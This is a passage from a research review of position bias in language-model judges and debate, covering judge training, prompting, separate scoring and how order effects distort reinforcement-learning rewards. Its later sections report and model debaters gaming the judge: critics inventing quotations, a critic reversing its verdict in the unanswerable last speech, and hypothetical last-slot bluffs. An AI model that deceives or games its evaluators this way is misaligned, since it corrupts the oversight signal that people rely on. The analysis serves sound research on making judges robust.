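| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 54% | 30% | 48% | 21% |
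| Trained on one random order | 58% | 38% | 39% | 22% |
| Trained on both orders | 59% | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| Rewarded only if right in both | 58% | 44% | 29% | 27% |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 53% | 37% | 31% | 32% |

Showing the judge both orders made it no more consistent than showing it one random order. The stricter reward did make it more consistent, moving 11% of the pairs out of the "only one" column. But slightly more than half of those pairs moved to "wrong in both", so average accuracy stayed the same. On JudgeBench's 350 harder pairs, the judge was still right 52% of the time in one order and 65% in the other.

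EvalPlanner was among the most consistent of the small judges, but almost half of its consistent verdicts were wrong, which makes it similar to the hypothetical judge that always picks the longer answer. Using a larger model made more difference than any change to the rewards. The 70-billion-parameter judge trained on both orders averaged 73% and was right in only one order on 23% of pairs.

Cai and colleagues cite two 2026 successors that train against several biases at once. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) added tempting wrong answers to the training pairs, such as answers with invented citations or a very confident tone. To counter position bias, they put the worse answer first. They measured how often one of 12 biases overturned a correct verdict. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the rate fell from 27% to 11%, compared with 21% after the same training without the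 tempting examples.

That figure combines all 12 biases, and the paper doesn't give a separate one for position after training. Its other results leave some doubt about how the training affected position bias. On four general benchmarks, a verdict counted as correct only if the judge was right in both orders. The specially trained judge beat the untrained model on all four, but scored 0.7 to 3.7 points lower than the judge trained without the tempting examples. If the extra examples had removed position bias without making the judge worse in other ways, it should have been right in both orders more often than the judge trained without them.

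Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, trained a judge to prefer judgments that stay the same when the order, length or formatting of the answers changes. Leaving out this stage lowered agreement with human annotators from 76.8% to 75.7%. Their main consistency measure, how often the judge's separate scores for two answers match its verdict on the pair, rose from 61% to 66%. This measure doesn't test whether the verdict changes when the two answers are swapped.

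Some judges trained without such precautions are very sensitive to order. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that one such judge, RRM-7B, scored 75.8% on a test of instruction-following with the answers in one order and 29.6% in another. The paper's own judge, Rubric-ARM, stayed stable, and its developers partly credit randomized order in training. But the two judges differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the randomization helped. *MJ1* (2026) applies J1's consistency reward to a judge of images and text.

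### Instructions and reasoning

Changing the prompt takes much less work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends telling the judge that order should not influence its evaluation, and requiring a detailed rationale before the verdict. It gives no measured effect for the instruction. The instruction could overcorrect, since Luchins's warnings about first impressions made his readers favour the second block instead. A developer who adds such an instruction should count the reversals toward each position with and without it, in case the bias has only changed direction.

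Researchers have tested whether reasoning before the verdict reduces position bias, with mixed results. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that written reasoning and larger models both reduced the bias considerably, and that models trained to reason at length performed almost equally well in any order. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, moving the correct answer from first to second place overturned 8% to 10% of correct verdicts for three reasoning models and 25% to 53% for the other general-purpose models. However, the two groups differ in much more than reasoning, and because the test always starts with the correct answer first, it mostly fails to detect a preference for the second position.

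*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found a benefit in having the judge skip reasoning. It measured the average gap between a judge's verdicts in the two orders, as well as the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight. The average squared gap was always smaller without reasoning, even where the average gap was larger. Reasoning had apparently produced more cases in which the judge strongly preferred one answer in one order and the other after the swap.

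A judge can also be equally accurate in both orders and still change its verdict on some pairs when the order is swapped, because the reversals cancel out. The reasoning models that Ebadian and colleagues tested were often right in only one order. Reasoning may prevent order effects on pairs that a model finds easy but not on close ones.

Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning may come from how researchers measure judges that don't reason. A common shortcut is to read the verdict from the probabilities of the first token the judge would generate. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 judges would not have started their response with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. When forced to start with one, they chose whichever answer came first. The shortcut shifted measured position bias by 42 points but changed accuracy by less than one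 point in seven of ten conditions. An experimenter who compares first-token verdicts with reasoned ones could therefore credit reasoning with removing a bias that the shortcut created.

A prompt that works for one judge may fail for another. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026), which had models sort single items into ordered classes, concludes that robustness to position depends on the combination of model, prompt and processing steps.

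### Scoring each answer alone

The judge can score each answer separately, without seeing the other, so neither comes first. The answer with the higher score wins, but some pairs end in a tie.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained this kind of judge on the same pairs as J1, rewarding it when it gave the better answer the higher score. On the 12,700 pairs, the small version scored the better answer higher 53.8% of the time and tied on 9.4%. Their best small paired judge was right in both orders on 44% of pairs, so they conclude that separate scoring does better.

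That comparison gives no credit for ties or reversals. If each earns half a point, separate scoring reaches 58.5% and the small judge trained on both orders reaches 58.8%. For the large models, the figures are 71.9% and 72.6%. Separate scoring therefore removed the effect of answer order with almost no loss of accuracy, but it was no better at recognising the right answer. Averaging several scores for each answer reduced the number of ties.

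Scoring answers separately introduces other kinds of order. Many prompts give the judge a list of possible scores with a description of each, which turns scoring into a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested six judges on such lists. To separate a preference for a score from a preference for its place, the researchers showed a five-point list in ten orders. Five were rotations of 1-2-3-4-5, such as 2-3-4-5-1, and five were rotations of 5-4-3-2-1, so each score appeared in each place twice. A judge indifferent to position would pick each place 20% of the time.

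| Judge, scoring news summaries | First option on the list | Last option on the list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, such as coherence and fluency, the order of the criteria also changed the scores.

To remedy this, balanced permutation averages an answer's scores over all ten orders. A judge that always picked the first option would then give every answer a 3. Its bias would no longer favour any answer, but its scores would carry no information. If a judge picked the first option on 30% of readings and otherwise gave each answer the score it deserved, the averages would move toward the middle, but better answers would still score higher. An answer that deserved a 5 would average 4.4, and one that deserved a 1 would average 1.6.

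Balanced permutation detectably improved agreement with human ratings in eight of 12 tests, compared with ten readings of the list in its usual order. The improvement was mainly for judges with a strong bias. For GPT-OSS-20B on news summaries, the correlation rose by 0.083. Random orders worked about as well. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement and five gave about 85%.

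If a developer keeps the list of score options in one fixed order, the same answer wins whichever answer the judge scores first, which satisfies the consistency condition. But the winner may still depend on that arbitrary order. In the same study, changing the order of the score options changed which of several candidate answers ranked best on 15% to 41% of prompts.

### Debate transcripts

The results above for PINE, judge training and separate scoring all come from finished answers or single texts. The nearest test to a debate is *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), in which models decided legal disputes after reading arguments from both parties. Reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. Eight judges significantly favoured one position, but order also changed many results in ways that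 a steady preference couldn't explain. The study didn't test a remedy.

Developers could train a judge on simultaneous debates in both orders, because the speeches in a round still make sense when swapped. In a sequential debate, a swap puts the reply before the speech it answers. Rewarding the judge for giving the same verdict in both orders could then teach it to ignore who is replying to whom, which it needs to know to tell whether an objection was answered.

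PINE would need the transcript split into two interchangeable blocks, one for each debater. This would separate each rebuttal from the claim it rebuts, though the model could still connect them through attention. Scoring each side separately fits debates worst, because a judge that reads only the 1934 side's speeches sees the argument that the plaque dates the first stone, but not whether the other side had an answer.

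### Remedies for human judges

Researchers can't check strict removal on a single person, because that person will remember their first verdict when they judge the same debate in reverse order. Researchers can only show the two orders to different groups and compare the groups' accuracy. Equal accuracy would not rule out individual order effects that cancel out.

Two obvious remedies did poorly in older persuasion experiments. Warnings made people overcorrect in Luchins's study. Delaying the verdict may create an order effect where there was none, as a week's wait did in Miller and Campbell's experiment. Requiring people to justify their decision looks more promising. In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), Tetlock had people judge a defendant's guilt from the evidence in a murder case. They showed a primacy effect unless they knew in advance that they would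 have to justify their judgment.

None of the experiments on human judges described earlier tested the effect of letting judges reread freely or use structured notes. Notes could help if they listed each claim beside its evidence and the reply to it, so the judge could compare the two sides point by point. The judge shouldn't use them to record who is ahead, because forming an opinion midway can itself produce an order effect.

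Making judges less sensitive to order might also make manipulation less rewarding. In the detective debates, Liu and colleagues found that readers chose the side with manipulative rhetoric 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. The order of the true side was fixed within each story, so this gap has the same weakness as their other results on order.

Those debates would suit a test of structured notes because their speeches still make sense when swapped. Each reader would judge one debate. Half the readers would take notes, and each half would be split between the two orders. If the true gap between the orders is 22 points and notes halve it, the experiment would need about 2,600 readers, compared with 369 in the original study, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

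## Order effects when verdicts become training rewards

When a judge's verdicts supply the reward in reinforcement learning, an order effect can weaken the model's incentive to be right. It can also teach the model how to win from a particular place in the debate, and randomizing the order of the sides doesn't prevent that.

### How much being right pays

Suppose the winner of a debate earns 1 and the loser 0, and chance decides which side comes first. As before, *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> are the judge's accuracy when the correct side comes first and second. The correct side then wins ½(*a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>) of its debates and the wrong side wins the rest, so the gap between their expected rewards is

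½(*a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>) − [1 − ½(*a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>)] = *a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> − 1.

The table shows this gap for a hypothetical judge with a correctness signal of 1. A position bias of 1.9 is about the largest estimated for the debate judges described earlier.

| Position bias | Gap if the correct side always comes first | Gap if it always comes second | Gap with random order |
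|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 1.9 | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0.24 |

If the bias is 1.9 and the correct side always goes second, the wrong side earns more reward, so training would teach the model to argue for wrong answers. A similar setup could arise by accident, for instance if a script always listed a weaker model's answer first.

With random order, the reward is weaker and noisier, but the correct side still earns more on average, however large a constant bias is. The judge picks the first side with probability *a*<sub>1</sub> when that side is right and 1 − *a*<sub>2</sub> when it is wrong. The difference between these probabilities is the gap in average reward between the correct and incorrect sides, and it stays above zero as long as being right makes the judge more likely to pick a side.

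As with accuracy, judging each debate in both orders reduces the noise but doesn't change the average gap. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders and rewarding each side with the resulting probability would restore the full gap of 0.46.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied how a weak reward affects learning. In their model, training shifts probability between good and bad solutions to a problem, and the grader sometimes makes mistakes. *J* is the share of good solutions the grader accepts minus the share of bad ones it accepts. In a debate with random order between a correct side and a wrong one, *J* equals *a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> − 1. If *J* is positive, bad solutions gradually disappear, and if it is negative, they take over. The researchers also used deliberately corrupted rewards to train a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to write Python programs. Its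 accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative.

Under this theory, a smaller positive *J* makes learning slower without changing where it ends. Late in training, the share of bad solutions left after *t* steps is about

*σ*/(*ηJt*),

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is the standard deviation of the reward for good solutions. For the invented judge, a bias of 1 means about 1.3 times as many steps to reach the same low error rate, and a bias of 1.9 means about 2.1 times as many.

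The theory applies to each question separately, so a positive average gap doesn't guarantee that training helps on every question. On a question where the false answer is easier to argue for, the correctness signal can be negative. The wrong side then earns more reward even with random order, and training makes the model worse on that question. The theory also treats the grader's mistakes as random, but a debater may learn to cause them.

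### When each role has a fixed slot

A debater's slot is its listing position or its turn in the speaking order. Some formats can't assign slots at random, because a critic needs a written solution to attack. Fixed slots needn't distort the reward if training compares outputs from the same slot.

Suppose a solver always speaks first, a critic always speaks last, and the judge favours the last speaker by 1. With a correctness signal of 1, the judge accepts 50% of correct solutions and 12% of wrong ones. The critic wins most debates, but a correct solution still gets an average reward 0.38 higher than a wrong one, the same gap as with random order.

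In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) built this kind of comparison into training. A single model played both sides of games such as tic-tac-toe, where moving first is an advantage. They kept a running average of the reward for each role in each game and subtracted it from each result, so the model got no credit for the advantage of its role. Without these separate averages, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps. The rules of the games decided the winner, so this experiment doesn't show how well the method works with a biased judge.

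Subtracting the average also lets the model learn a different strategy for each slot. In *SPIRAL* this was intentional, since the prompt told the model which role it was playing. In a debate, training this way could reward tactics that work only because of the speaking order.

### Tactics for a known slot

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes random errors in a reward, which average out, from bias that depends on the text, which training will increasingly exploit. A constant preference for the first position behaves like random error when positions are assigned at random. But a debater that knows its position can tailor its speech to it, and the judge's errors then depend on the text. The survey models human errors as random, which understates human bias if people also favour the last word.

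The problem is clearest in the last speech, which nobody can answer. In the footbridge dispute, the 1931 side could use it to invent a newspaper report of a reopening. Suppose the wrong side wins 27% of debates when it argues plainly. When it bluffs, suppose it wins 50% if the opponent can't answer and 2% if the opponent can. Suppose also that the last speaker is chosen at random and that the correct side always argues plainly.

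| The wrong side's strategy | Wins when speaking first | Wins when speaking last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Always bluffs | 2% | 50% | 26% |
| Bluffs only when speaking last | 27% | 50% | 38% |

A debater would gain nothing from bluffing if it had to write without knowing its slot. A debater that knows its slot wins 38% of the time, and the reward gap falls from 0.46 to 0.23. Random assignment only gives each debater the chance to bluff equally often.

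The reduced gap is about the same as the one from a position bias of 1.9, but this one can keep shrinking. If training improved the bluff until it won 80% of the time when unanswered, the wrong side would win 53% of its debates and the gap would be negative. A constant position bias can't make the gap negative when the order is random.

Hiding the slot would remove the incentive for this bluff because the bluff loses so much reward when the opponent can reply. It wouldn't stop a tactic that helps in one slot and is harmless in the other. For example, a writer could end every answer with a warning that the next one contains a common mistake. The warning might help when the answer comes first and do little harm when it comes second, so it would increase the writer's average reward.

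To find out whether debaters learn such tactics, researchers could track accuracy during training, separately for debates where the correct side speaks last and debates where the wrong side does. A growing difference would be a warning sign, but it could also arise because honest debaters are getting better at using a final reply. A stronger test would be to tell a debater that its speech is the last one and then let the opponent answer. If the trained debater makes more false claims when told it speaks last than when told the opponent will answer, and the untrained debater doesn't, training has taught it a tactic for the last slot.

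The same approach works for listing position in a simultaneous debate. Researchers could train one group of debaters that know their position and another group that don't, then compare the two groups' speeches and the judge's accuracy.

### What the training studies did about order

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces people's preferences with a language model's. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) measured position bias in three sizes of PaLM 2, now an old model, by having each compare pairs of summaries in both orders.

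| Judge | Same position picked in both orders | Favoured position in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (large) | 18% | First, in 94% |
| PaLM 2 S (small) | 21% | Second, in 91% |
| PaLM 2 XS (extra small) | 56% | Second, in 99% |

Lee and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities over the two answer orders and trained a reward model to predict the averages. The reward model then scored one answer at a time, and those scores trained the final model. Because answers had no position at that stage, the final model could not exploit position to earn a higher score. *HRLAIF* (2024) describes a later system that also compares each pair in both orders and averages the scores.

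Averaging probabilities still weakens the reward. If the judge has a signal of 1 and a bias of 1.9 on a pair, the average is 62% instead of 73%. A reward model that reproduced this average would put the two answers 0.48 apart on the log-odds scale instead of 1.

PaLM 2 XS, the most biased judge, still provided a useful reward. People preferred summaries from a model trained on its preferences to those from the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% when PaLM 2 L was the judge. This fits the idea that a weaker reward can still teach a model the desired behavior, though the two judges also differed in ability.

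In another version, PaLM 2 XS scored each summary alone during training, with no reward model. People preferred the resulting model's summaries 60% of the time over those from the model trained on PaLM 2 XS's paired comparisons. Avoiding position bias may have helped. Scoring the latest summaries directly may also have helped, because a reward model trained on early outputs becomes outdated.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a language model to debate questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The two sides debated simultaneously, with two speeches each, and the judge read them in random order. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and training favoured the one that won more of the judge's confidence. After this training, the judge was right 4 percentage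 points more often.

The debaters' prompts didn't include the order in which the judge would read their speeches, although a name such as "Debater A" could reveal it if A always came first. Both sides knew that their opponent couldn't answer their second speech, so either could have saved a bluff for it. There is little sign that this harmed the verdicts, since judges were equally accurate on one-turn and two-turn debates. The trained debaters quoted the stories more, and their win rates with a different, untrained judge followed nearly the same pattern. That makes it less likely that they were exploiting one judge's quirks, but the two judges could share a position bias.

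Kenton and colleagues (2026) used sequential debates with fixed roles and did not randomize or swap the speaking order. In the main format, the critic spoke last. Even so, the solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, above the 72.6% reached when the judge saw only the solution and below the 77.3% reached when the reward came from the known answers. Accuracy also held up as training continued, whereas without a critic it fell because the solver learned to fool the judge.

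This result depended on a limit of 50 to 150 words for the critic. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate. Both length and speaking last helped the critic, so the experiment doesn't show how much speaking last contributed.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a weaker judge, which couldn't reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. When the critic spoke last, it often bluffed by inventing quotations or claiming that the solver had misread the problem. It behaved much the same when the solver could reply, so the bluffs weren't specific to speaking last. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more accurate and improved the solver's solutions. The solver filled its final reply with bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic, which could be a tactic for the last speech or a response to an aggressive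 critic.

In a separate test, the judge compared two solutions and the winner earned the whole reward. The solver learned to exploit this judge faster than a judge that saw a single solution. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to preferences unrelated to correctness, but they don't report how they ordered the solutions, so it's unclear whether a preference for one position contributed.

The paper compares its main results with those of a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, which also used sequential debates with fixed roles and always had the critic speak last. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. In a version where the critic spoke twice, it learned to call the solution correct in its first speech and wrong in its last, when the solver could no longer reply.

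| Study | Format | Order | Did the trained model know its slot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Pairs of finished answers | Both orders, averaged | It had none, because the reward model scored single answers |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Simultaneous debate | Random | The prompts gave no listing position |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Sequential debate | Fixed by role | Yes |
| The concurrent experiment | Sequential debate, critic last | Fixed by role | Yes |

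None of these studies measured slot-specific tactics. The critic that changed its verdict in its last speech comes closest to showing one, but that evidence comes from reading transcripts, and the solver never spoke last in that experiment. A critic might make the same reversal even if it expected a reply. An experiment could test this by giving the solver a final reply in every debate and telling the critic about it beforehand in only half of them.
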